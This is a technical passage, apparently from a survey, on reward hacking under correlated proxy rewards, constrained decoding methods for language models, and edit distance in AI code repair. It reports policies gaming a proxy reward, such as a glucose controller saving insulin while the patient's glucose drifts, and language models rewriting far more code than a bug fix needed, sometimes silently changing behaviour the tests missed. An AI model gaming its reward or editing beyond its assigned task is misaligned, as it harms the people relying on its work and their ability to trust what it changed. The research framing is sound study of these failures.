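Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit distributions, which give how often each combination of state and action occurs. The proof separates out the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. This part has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a given shift in visits can raise its average.

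No such guarantee exists for action distributions. For any f-divergence between them and any penalty that increases with it, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which the penalised proxy score improves while the true reward falls below the base policy's. Their construction resembles the robot's one-way door because the new policy only doubles a small chance of entering a state it can't leave.

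They trained policies with each kind of penalty in five settings, with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength; higher is better.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato-watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
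| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Visits, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Comparing the states the policies visit helps most in the glucose task. The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, and a policy could give slightly less insulin at each decision, staying close to the base policy, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in visited states penalizes that drift directly.

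The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In theory, chi-squared deters unfamiliar behaviour more strongly, because its penalty grows with the probability ratio, while KL's grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. A situation that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as about 1,000 under chi-squared and 6.9 under KL. But the measured difference was modest in three of the four settings with visit penalties. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared visited states without the actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68), and chi-squared barely improved on the base policy in traffic, at −2.18.

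The chatbot column has no separate results for visits because the two comparisons are the same in that setting. The chatbot writes one reply to each prompt, and its reply doesn't affect which prompts come next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter once language models are trained over long conversations or with tools.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find two weaknesses in the method, one of them practical. Visit distributions have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues report that this network was undertrained, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the base policy never did, where the guarantee doesn't apply. These visits became much rarer when the network was trained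 more thoroughly.

The other weakness is that the bound is loose. Some of the shift in visits shows up as a gain in the proxy, and the correlation fixes how much of that gain carries over to the true reward. Only the rest of the shift can do unexpected harm. If G is the proxy gain, the worst possible true gain is therefore

rG − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

With r = 0.3, G = 1 and χ² = 4, this is −1.35 standard deviations, while the earlier bound gives −3.03. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise the exact worst case. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's in all five settings and remained competitive on the true reward. Comparing worst-case returns favours a method designed for the worst case, and the comparison leaves out episodes that enter situations unknown to the base policy. Their stronger criticism is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty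 strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outputs, not on how similar the outputs are. Suppose a car's controller steers 10 degrees with probability 0.9, and 11 or 90 degrees with probability 0.05 each. If a rule forbids exactly 10 degrees, conditioning makes 11 and 90 degrees equally likely, although 11 is much closer to 10. Always choosing 11 would give a KL divergence from the original distribution of 3.0 nats, compared with 2.3 for conditioning.

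KL divergence also does not account for the severity of an error. Raising the chance of a wrong drug dose from 1% to 2% adds exactly as much to the divergence as the same increase for a spelling mistake. A designer who wants to treat these errors differently has to include severity in the constraint or in a separate score.

Conditioning also preserves the proportions among allowed outputs, which is useful only if those proportions are sensible. When P is 0.001, the filter chooses among outputs that the model almost never produces, and the model may rank them badly. Miyaoka and Inoue's experiments with positive text suggest what can happen. Their filter works token by token instead of conditioning whole texts, but it also has few good options to choose from. At the strictest setting, each new token had to leave the text at least as positive as before. The filter rejected about 10,500 candidate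 tokens per passage of up to 30 tokens, compared with 299 to 575 at looser settings, and one sample degenerated into hashtags. GPT-5-mini rated the strictest setting's text 0.324 for naturalness, against 0.375 without a filter. But a looser setting with only 575 rejections scored 0.327, so the number of rejections alone doesn't explain the decline.

The KL divergence, −ln P, can at least serve as a warning. A filter that redraws rejected outputs can estimate it from the number of rejections. If P, the chance that a draw passes, were 3% or more, 100 rejections in a row would have less than a 5% chance. Where inaction is safe, the filter could then refuse or ask a person instead of redrawing until some very unlikely output passes.

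## Constrained decoding, token by token and over whole sequences

A language model writes one token at a time, but most rules apply to the finished text. One way to enforce a rule is to redraw whole texts until one passes. This samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the rule, but it can take many attempts. Constrained decoding enforces the rule at every token, so the first text it finishes is valid. Developers use it to make models write program code, database queries and JSON, a standard format for structured data. It is much faster than redrawing when the model has a small probability P of following the rule unaided, but it generally produces a different distribution over texts from redrawing.

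### Masking and renormalising

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The filter finds the tokens after which the text can still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule, and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, α, and draws the next token. This is called masking. For example, if a reply has to be a JSON object and the model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.02, then α is 0.02 and the filter writes the brace with certainty.

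Each step conditions the model's next-token distribution on the allowed tokens, so it is a KL projection with a divergence of −ln α, where α is the total probability the model gave those tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the KL divergence of the masked model's distribution over whole texts from the original model's is the sum of −ln α along a text, averaged over the texts the masked model generates.

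They also derive the probability of each valid text y under masking, which is p(y) divided by the product of the α values along it. Conditioning would divide every valid text's probability by the same number, P, but the divisor under masking varies from text to text. Masking therefore favors the texts along which the filter removed the most probability. As a result, making the smallest possible change at every token does not, in general, make the smallest change to the distribution over texts.

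### The five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The constraint is that if the first bit is 0, the rest must be 0 too. This allows 17 of the 32 possible strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

Both first bits are allowed, so masking leaves them equally likely. If the first bit is 1, masking removes nothing after that. If it is 0, masking removes half the probability at each of the four remaining steps, and the string is always 00000.

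| Distribution | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each other allowed string | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1.39 |
| Conditioning | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0.63 |

The figure for masking is the average of the sum of −ln α over the strings it generates. The sum is 4 ln 2 for half of these strings and zero for the other half, so the average is 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. The figure for conditioning is −ln(17/32), or 0.63 nats. The gap widens with length. For strings of 21 bits under the same rule, the figures are 6.9 nats for masking and 0.69 for conditioning.

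The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a function that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a machine learning library. The model's most likely name for the function to call was matrix_rank, with a probability of 57.44%, but PyTorch had removed that function. The correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, had 19.21%, and matrix_power, which does something else, had 0.20%. Masking made matrix_power the most likely answer, at 57.70%. The filter allowed "matrix" because several valid names begin with it, then blocked "rank", which had a probability of 99.59% at that point. Conditioning would have kept linalg.matrix_rank 96 times as likely as matrix_power.

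### The correct rule for the next token

Let S(x) be the probability that the model, writing on from the partial text x without a filter, finishes with an allowed text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next token is v, given that the finished text is allowed, is

p(v|x) S(xv)/S(x),

where xv is the text with v added. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) identify this as a Doob transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a later event. To check that it gives the right distribution over texts, multiply the factors along a whole text. Every intermediate S cancels. What remains is p(y) times S of the finished text, which is 1, divided by S of the empty text, which is P.

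In the five-bit example, S is 17/32 before the first bit, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore ½ × (1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17. The same rule would give masking if every nonzero S were 1.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is correct at a given step exactly when S is the same after every allowed token. Otherwise, the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the correct one is at most the log of the ratio between the largest and smallest S. For the first bit, the ratio is 16, so the bound is 2.77 nats. The actual divergence is about 0.75 nats, and this is the whole gap between masking and conditioning because the later bits add nothing.

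Masking can be accurate even when the model seldom follows the rule. Suppose a model opens with a brace once in 1,000 replies, but always writes valid JSON after a brace. Masking and conditioning then give the same distribution, with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original model. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any probability P of following the rule, there is some model and some allowed set for which the bias of masking is at least proportional to −ln P. This is a narrower result than the paper's claim that the bias is universal.

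Computing S exactly is usually impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are 10¹⁰⁰ continuations, and the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the sum has no shortcut. Estimating S by sampling would mean drawing many completions for every candidate token at every step. Özgü and colleagues describe methods that train a simpler model to imitate the language model, then compute S exactly for the simpler model. These methods need the rule written as a machine with a fixed number of states, so they can't directly handle a nested grammar such as SQL's.

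### Weighting and redrawing masked texts

Let w be the product of the α values along a masked text. The filter already computes w, which measures how much masking has inflated the text's probability. In the five-bit example, w is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings.

Ye and colleagues accept each masked text with probability w and otherwise start again. The chance of writing and then accepting y is p(y)/w × w = p(y), so the accepted texts follow the conditioned distribution exactly. The overall acceptance rate is P, so the method needs as many attempts on average as plain redrawing, which is 1.9 for the five bits. Its advantage is that it still returns a valid text after K rejections, by drawing K more masked texts and picking one with probability proportional to w. The remaining bias shrinks to zero as K grows.

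Sequential Monte Carlo generates several partial texts in parallel. It multiplies each text's weight by α at every token, and periodically copies the texts with high weights and drops those with low weights. This can eliminate a bad start before the model generates the rest of the text. The output distribution approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of texts grows, but can be far from it with only a few.

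Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead starts with one valid text and repeatedly proposes a replacement. If the current text has weight w and each proposal is a fresh masked text with weight w′, the method accepts the proposal with probability w′/w, or with certainty if w′ is larger. It always accepts a move from 00000 to another string, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one proposal and 0.07 after five, and approaches 1/17, or 0.059, so stopping early leaves some of masking's bias in place.

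### Learning from dead ends

Grammar-aligned decoding is a name for the general aim of matching the conditioned distribution, but it is also associated with a particular algorithm, ASAp. ASAp sets its estimate of S to 1 for every partial text it hasn't explored, so it samples its first text by ordinary masking. It then records how much probability the rule removed, lowers its estimates of S accordingly, and uses them for the next text. In the five-bit example, generating 00000 once is enough to lower the estimate of S after a 0 to its correct value, 1/16. A real grammar has far more branches, and the estimates improve only as samples accumulate.

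AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimate to revise a text while the model is still writing it. When the filter removes some probability, AdapTrack recalculates how likely each earlier token should have been. It keeps each token with probability (new estimate)/(old estimate), and otherwise goes back and draws a different one. If the five-bit model starts with 0, the chances of keeping that 0 as it writes the remaining bits are 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The model draws 0 first with probability ½, so the probability of drawing it and keeping it to the end is exactly 1/17. In the PyTorch example, AdapTrack keeps "matrix" only 0.91% of the time.

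Li and colleagues prove that every output is valid and that the texts explored during decoding have the right relative probabilities. The proof of correct relative probabilities doesn't cover unexplored texts. They tested the method on functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine learning library. Version 2 still offers these functions under longer names. The prompt didn't specify the version, but the filter had the list of valid names. They also used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with a filter that checks types in the language TypeScript. The table gives the percentage that Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, got right in a single attempt.

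| Task | No filter | Masking | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1 names | 61.6 | 66.1 | 80.2 |
| TensorFlow 2 names | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| TensorFlow 2 names in real files from GitHub | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

As theory predicts, the gains are largest where the model strongly prefers a forbidden name that shares its beginning with valid ones. Across four models, backtracking needed about 20% more calls to the model than masking for the TensorFlow 1 names, and 60% more for TensorFlow 2. Backtracking at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

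Li and colleagues also measured distortion, drawing 2,000 texts for each problem in three sets of formal language tasks. Compared with masking, backtracking reduced the KL divergence by 2.1 and 3.0 on two of the sets, but by only 0.1 on the third. ASAp did better than masking on only one set, by 0.01, so its improvement with more samples can be too slow to matter.

### Predicting validity from the parser

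A filter that enforces a grammar already runs a parser, which tracks the text's position in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks partly written words. Özgü and colleagues use the states of both to predict S. They draw 1,000 unfiltered texts for each grammar and label every position in each text by whether the finished text was valid. They then train a small model to predict the label from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. Training takes at most five minutes. During decoding, the filter multiplies each allowed token's probability by the model's prediction and renormalises.

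The output is always valid, because the correction can't restore a forbidden token. The distribution isn't guaranteed to be right, because two partial texts can leave the parser in the same state even when the language model is far more likely to finish one correctly than the other.

They tested the method, SHIM, with the open model Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit-manipulation formulas. They measured distortion as KL(t‖q), where t is the conditioned distribution and q is the method's. The table gives averages over the grammars.

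| Method | KL(t‖q) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.13 | 2.45 |

SHIM was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoids starts that lead to long forced endings. The comparison with ASAp is less informative because the limit of 100 samples stopped ASAp well before it could converge. In a separate pilot, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text.

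These divergences cover only the valid texts that appeared in 1,000 unfiltered draws. Masking's worst errors can be texts that the model would hardly ever write, such as the call to matrix_power, so these figures may understate how much masking distorts the output. SHIM was also less consistent on SQL, where it reduced the divergence for three of four queries but raised it from 0.25 to 0.38 for the only one that had to join two tables. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one text, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds.

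### Drafting before constraining

The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own, in nats, is the sum of its divergence from the conditioned distribution and −ln P, where P is the probability that the model's unmasked output satisfies the constraint. All the corrections so far reduce the first term. Reducing the second requires changing the model's distribution, which a different prompt can do.

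Reddy and colleagues let the model write a free draft, add the draft to the prompt, and mask tokens only when the model generates the final answer. A model that has just worked through a problem is more likely to write in the required format, so α is higher at each step. The final answer is always valid, but it is drawn from a distribution conditioned on the draft, which is not guaranteed to be close to the original model's distribution conditioned on the rule.

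On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the share of correct and valid answers rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. The average across six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The model has to generate the draft as well as the answer, although a smaller model can do the formatting.

One of their examples suggests that much of this gain has little to do with masking's bias. The model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put only the answer in a JSON field. Under masking it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and with a draft it wrote the correct answer, 14. The format fixes every token except the answer. If the model is equally likely to close the field properly after any answer, S is the same for all answers, and exact conditioning would produce 27 as often as masking does. The format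 left the model no room to work through the problem, and a more faithful sampler wouldn't change that.

### A barrier function for text

CBF-LLM, Miyaoka and Inoue's KL counterpart of the control barrier quadratic programme, masks tokens with a barrier function instead of a grammar. The barrier h(x) is a sentiment classifier's positive score for the text x, minus the larger of its negative and neutral scores. A token t passes if

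h(xt) ≥ γh(x),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Larger values are stricter here, whereas a larger γ loosened the robot's barrier condition. At γ = 0 the text only has to stay positive, and at γ = 1 its score may never fall. Miyaoka and Inoue liken γ = 1 to a blocklist, but in their inequality it is γ = 0 that blocks only the tokens that would make the text undesirable.

The experiment used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts as prompts, and Llama 3 8B continued each for up to 30 tokens. The posts were selected because they started positively but turned non-positive when the model continued them without a filter. GPT-5-mini rated the results.

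| γ | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Miyaoka and Inoue see a trade-off between positivity and naturalness that γ controls, but it is clear only at the strictest setting, γ = 1. From 0 to 0.8, neither score rises or falls steadily, and with 50 prompts the differences could easily be noise. The filter was also about four times slower at γ = 1 than at the other settings because it called the classifier more often.

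A grammar mask rules out tokens that make a valid ending impossible, while the CBF-LLM filter checks only the score after the next token. The filter can therefore accept a token that leaves very few acceptable successors. It can also block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the third or fourth word, although the complete sentence is positive.

The multi-step version checks blocks of three tokens. It draws blocks from the model until K of them pass the condition, then picks one of those K with probability proportional to the probability the model gives it. Miyaoka and Inoue compared this version, at γ = 0.2, with a method that draws K blocks and keeps the one with the best score, even if that score isn't positive.

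| K | Non-positive texts, CBF-LLM and best-of-K | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% and 30% | 0.722 and 0.592 | 0.157 and 0.309 |
| 4 | 0% and 2% | 0.718 and 0.695 | 0.333 and 0.655 |
| 5 | 0% and 0% | 0.727 and 0.701 | 0.419 and 1.05 |

The filter's advantage is greatest when K is small, because best-of-K returns a bad block when all K draws are bad. However, the multi-step method isn't a KL projection. Taking the first block that passes would sample exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on passing, but the method draws several and favours the more probable ones. This counts the model's probabilities twice and pushes the text towards common phrases. It may partly explain why the method's naturalness scores are nearly double the 0.375 of unfiltered text in the single-step test, though scores from separate experiments may not be comparable.

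### When the model's distribution is the wrong target

Even a sampler that conditions perfectly on a rule will exclude valid outputs if the rule rejects them. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested masking with a TypeScript type checker that works on unfinished programs. This checker rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. When sampling had little randomness, masking lowered all six models' shares of HumanEval programs that passed their tests, by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. The best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

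Without a filter, one model called a helper function, isPalindrome, and defined it further down. With masking, the model wrote "is", the checker ruled out the rest of the name, and the model completed the call as isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Without the filter, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

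AdapTrack's programming tests used a corrected version of the same checker, so they give some idea of how much a better sampler can recover. With one attempt per problem, backtracking beat masking for all four models on both sets of problems. But two models still solved fewer MBPP problems with backtracking than without a filter. StarCoder2 7B's score fell from 56.7% without a filter to 54.4% with backtracking, and CodeLlama 7B's fell from 48.7% to 47.7%. Backtracking can find the model's preferred program only among those the checker accepts, so it can't recover a good program that the checker wrongly rejects.

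Biagiola and colleagues confirmed that the checker matters by testing masking on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a checker that accepted every valid file, masking improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. They also trained two models to write TypeScript that the incomplete checker accepts. For Qwen-2.5-32B, this raised the HumanEval score under masking by 5.3 points, about half the original gap. For the smallest model, the gap closed, but largely because its unfiltered score dropped.

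Even with a perfect rule, the model's distribution can depend on details nobody meant to matter. Le changed only the name of a JSON field, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. Each name defines its own conditioned distribution, and fidelity gives no reason to prefer either.

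A developer can also train the model under the mask, using a reward to determine how far it should move. In *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), the model generates outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model is used to score each output by its probability given the input and by the probability of the input given the output. The second score is low if the output has lost information. A KL penalty keeps the trained model near the original.

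They compared the method with sampling that takes more computation, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The tasks were to translate English into written sign-language glosses, classify scientific abstracts by topic, and find names in text. They measured computation by the amount of text generated, relative to a single masked answer that takes the most probable token at each step.

| Method | Cost | Glosses | Topics | Names |
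|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single masked answer | 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial texts | 3 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Best of ten masked samples by the second score | 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Ten samples, also corrected for masking's bias | 10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten texts | 10 | 0.24 | – | 0.58 |
| GrammarRL | 1, plus training | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

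The two ten-sample rows come closest to isolating the value of fidelity, because they use the same score and differ mainly in the correction for masking's bias. The correction helped slightly on two tasks and hurt on the third. Training had a much larger effect on the glosses but did worse than the ten-sample methods on topics.

Probability under the original model was also a poor guide when used alone. Training the same small model only on the first score lowered its topic result from 0.38 to 0.29. This shows that a model's most probable outputs may not be the most useful, but it isn't direct evidence against conditioning, which matches a distribution rather than maximising probability. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Their method also requires new training for each new grammar, whereas masking and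 backtracking can enforce one immediately.

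## Edit distance in code repair

Constrained decoding controls code while a model is writing it, but often the code already exists and needs repair because it fails its tests. The nominal output is then the faulty program, and the allowed set contains the programs that pass the tests. The usual measure of a repair's size is edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns the faulty program into the repaired one.

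Some repair tools search directly for the passing program nearest to the original. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) describes one, DirectFix, which uses a constraint solver to make the program pass its tests while changing as few parts of it as possible. A language model instead writes a new version of the code, which may be much further from the original than necessary.

### Computing the distance

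Suppose the line `return a[i]` is wrong because it should return the next item in the list, `return a[i+1]`. Split both lines into tokens, which here means the names, numbers and symbols of the programming language. Let D(j,k) be the distance between the first j tokens of the original and the first k tokens of the repair. Turning j tokens into nothing takes j deletions, so D(j,0) = j, and likewise D(0,k) = k. Every other value follows from three earlier ones:

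D(j,k) = min{D(j−1,k) + 1, D(j,k−1) + 1, D(j−1,k−1) + c}.

The first option deletes a token and the second inserts one. The third pairs the two latest tokens, with c = 0 if they match and c = 1 if one must replace the other. The table gives D for the example, leaving out the shared word `return`, which adds nothing to the distance.

| | Nothing | `a` | `[` | `i` | `+` | `1` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
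| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| `a` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `[` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `i` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `]` | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is in the bottom right cell. The closing brackets match, so this cell copies the 2 diagonally above it, which counts the insertions of `+` and `1`. Comparing two 1,000-token programs this way requires filling in a million cells, which a computer does quickly.

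### Characters, tokens, lines and tree nodes

If an earlier line has already stored i + 1 in a variable called `next`, the repair `return a[next]` would work just as well. Which repair is smaller depends on the unit used to count edits.

| Unit | Change to `a[i+1]` | Change to `a[next]` |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 2 | 4 |
| Token | 2 | 1 |
| Syntax-tree node | 2 | 2 |
| Line | 1 | 1 |

A syntax tree represents the nested structure of a program, with a node for each name, number and operation. The edit counts for nodes follow *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), which counts only insertions and deletions, so replacing `i` with `next` counts as two edits. Lines are the coarsest unit, so rewriting one long line counts as one edit, while correcting a single symbol on each of two lines counts as two.

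Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, tested which unit of edit distance best matches human judgement. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science saw pairs of test-passing patches for 50 Java bugs and chose the more reasonable patch in each pair. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, character edit distance scored 0.65 to 0.87, depending on the annotator, while the number of changed lines scored 0.36 to 0.51 and the number of changed tokens 0.19 to 0.34. However, their token count added up insertions and deletions, so it differs slightly from the token distance in the table above. In a different set of patches, Zhu and colleagues found an agreement of 0.90 between token edit distance and developers' views on which patch was easier to review. Together, the two results don't favour characters over tokens.

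The unit of edit distance matters most when patches are close in size. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training a model to make small repairs and got the same ranking whether they measured edits by tokens, lines or syntax trees.

They also tried and rejected CodeBLEU, a similarity score based partly on shared runs of tokens. In two of their examples, one model fixed the bug and renamed some nearby variables, while another rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated the rewrite as the smaller change, because renaming a variable breaks up many runs of tokens, while rewriting a statement leaves the surrounding runs intact.

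### Dividing by length

Ten changed tokens matter more in a short function than in a long one, so researchers usually divide the distance by some measure of length. If that measure is the length of the faulty program, the divisor is the same for every repair and the ranking of repairs stays the same. The ranking can change if the divisor is the length of the faulty or repaired program, whichever is longer. For example, if a faulty program has 100 tokens, a repair that substitutes 60 of them has a normalised distance of 60/100 = 0.6. A repair that keeps every token and adds 100 more has a distance of 100/200 = 0.5, so it counts as smaller despite making more edits.

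Another method scales edit sizes across several models so that the smallest edit scores 0 and the largest scores 1. If three models change 10, 20 and 110 characters, their scores are 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the third model, the second would score 1 for the same edit.

### How much do models over-edit?

To measure unnecessary editing, a researcher needs to know how small the repair could have been. Zhu and colleagues arranged this by starting with 400 correct Python functions and inserting one or two small faults in each, such as swapping < for <=. Undoing the faults gives a known minimal patch, which for half the functions is a single token. They removed comments and formatting, and divided the token distance by the length of the longer program. With C for the faulty code, G for the reference repair and M for the model's repair, the excess distance is

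E = d(M,C) − d(G,C).

In a 100-token function with a one-token fault, a model that fixes the fault and needlessly replaces 19 other tokens has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. This is close to the average of 0.195 found across 50 model settings, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

GPT-5.4's 60-line insertion is an extreme case. It validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and the tests required none of this. Among the models that passed in all five attempts at this bug, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Skill at repair doesn't explain the difference well. In the main test, without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the time with an excess of 0.070, and GPT-5.5 passed 80.8% with an excess of 0.299. Newer models have since replaced both.

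Telling the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" when asking them to fix the function substantially reduced the average excess, to 0.131, and lowered it in all 50 settings. The pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models could evidently make smaller repairs, but many of them didn't take a request to fix a bug to mean they should leave the rest of the code alone.

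Human judgement supports the measure. Three developers compared 100 pairs of patches without knowing which model had written each patch. They usually found the patch with less surplus editing easier to review, and they judged it more faithful to the original in 96.9% of the pairs where a majority had a preference.

A repair can have a large excess without containing unnecessary edits. One annotator audited 100 passing repairs with high excess and reached a verdict on 96. Of these, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. The reference patch also isn't always the smallest fix. In the training experiments, 8.5% of correct repairs to unfamiliar kinds of fault changed fewer tokens than the reference. One possible reason is that an inserted fault can be harmless. In one published example, the reference patch removes a sort setting that had no effect, so a repair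 could presumably leave it in and still pass.

Some of the extra edits changed the code's behaviour, which is more serious than clutter. GPT-5.5 reviewed the 530 passing repairs with the highest excess and judged that about 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests didn't catch. Other models agreed only moderately on this label, so the figure is rough.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) estimates what share of a repair's edited lines was necessary. On 484 programs with faults spanning several lines, GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%), but a smaller share of its edits was necessary (60.9% against 77.8%). Both models had instructions to make minimal edits. In a separate experiment on single-line faults, letting models retry after seeing the test results raised their pass rates but generally not the share of necessary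 edits. The models seem to have found working code by changing more, without getting better at locating the fault.

### Editing another model's code

A filter may have to repair code that a different model wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. Five models each wrote their own versions of existing Rust functions, and every model then made the same requested change to every version. The four open models changed their own code less than other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern.

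The models may be rewriting unfamiliar code in their own style. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. However, each model could supply only the functions it had written correctly, which ranged from 79 for Olmo3 7B to 603 for Qwen3.5. The comparisons therefore cover different tasks, and scaling the distances within each task only partly corrects for that.

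A detailed instruction to change only what was necessary didn't reliably make Olmo3 7B's edits smaller. The average edit shrank slightly on code from three models and grew on code from two.

### Training models to make smaller edits

The simplest way to teach small repairs is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce known minimal patches. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own repairs and the developer rewards those that pass with few edits. Zhu and colleagues compared these and two intermediate methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their reward was 0.1 − E for a repair that passed and −0.2 for one that failed.

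| Training method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new kinds of fault | Excess, new kinds | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copy its own smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

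Training the model to copy the reference repairs taught it to undo particular faults, but it failed more than half the time on others. Its excess edit distance was tiny, though measured only on the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning maintained the pass rate on new faults, made smaller edits than the two intermediate methods, and did not lower the general coding score, which was 32.6% before training. It also roughly halved the excess on real Java bugs, from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model fixed only about 7% of them both before and after training.

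Under this reward, a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failing one, so the model would do better to fail than to rewrite the function correctly. That may be acceptable when every fault has a tiny fix, but it would be a bad rule for faults that need larger ones.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, avoid this. They measure edit cost as the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. A failing repair earns 0, and a correct one earns

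1 − βσ((cost − mean)/s),

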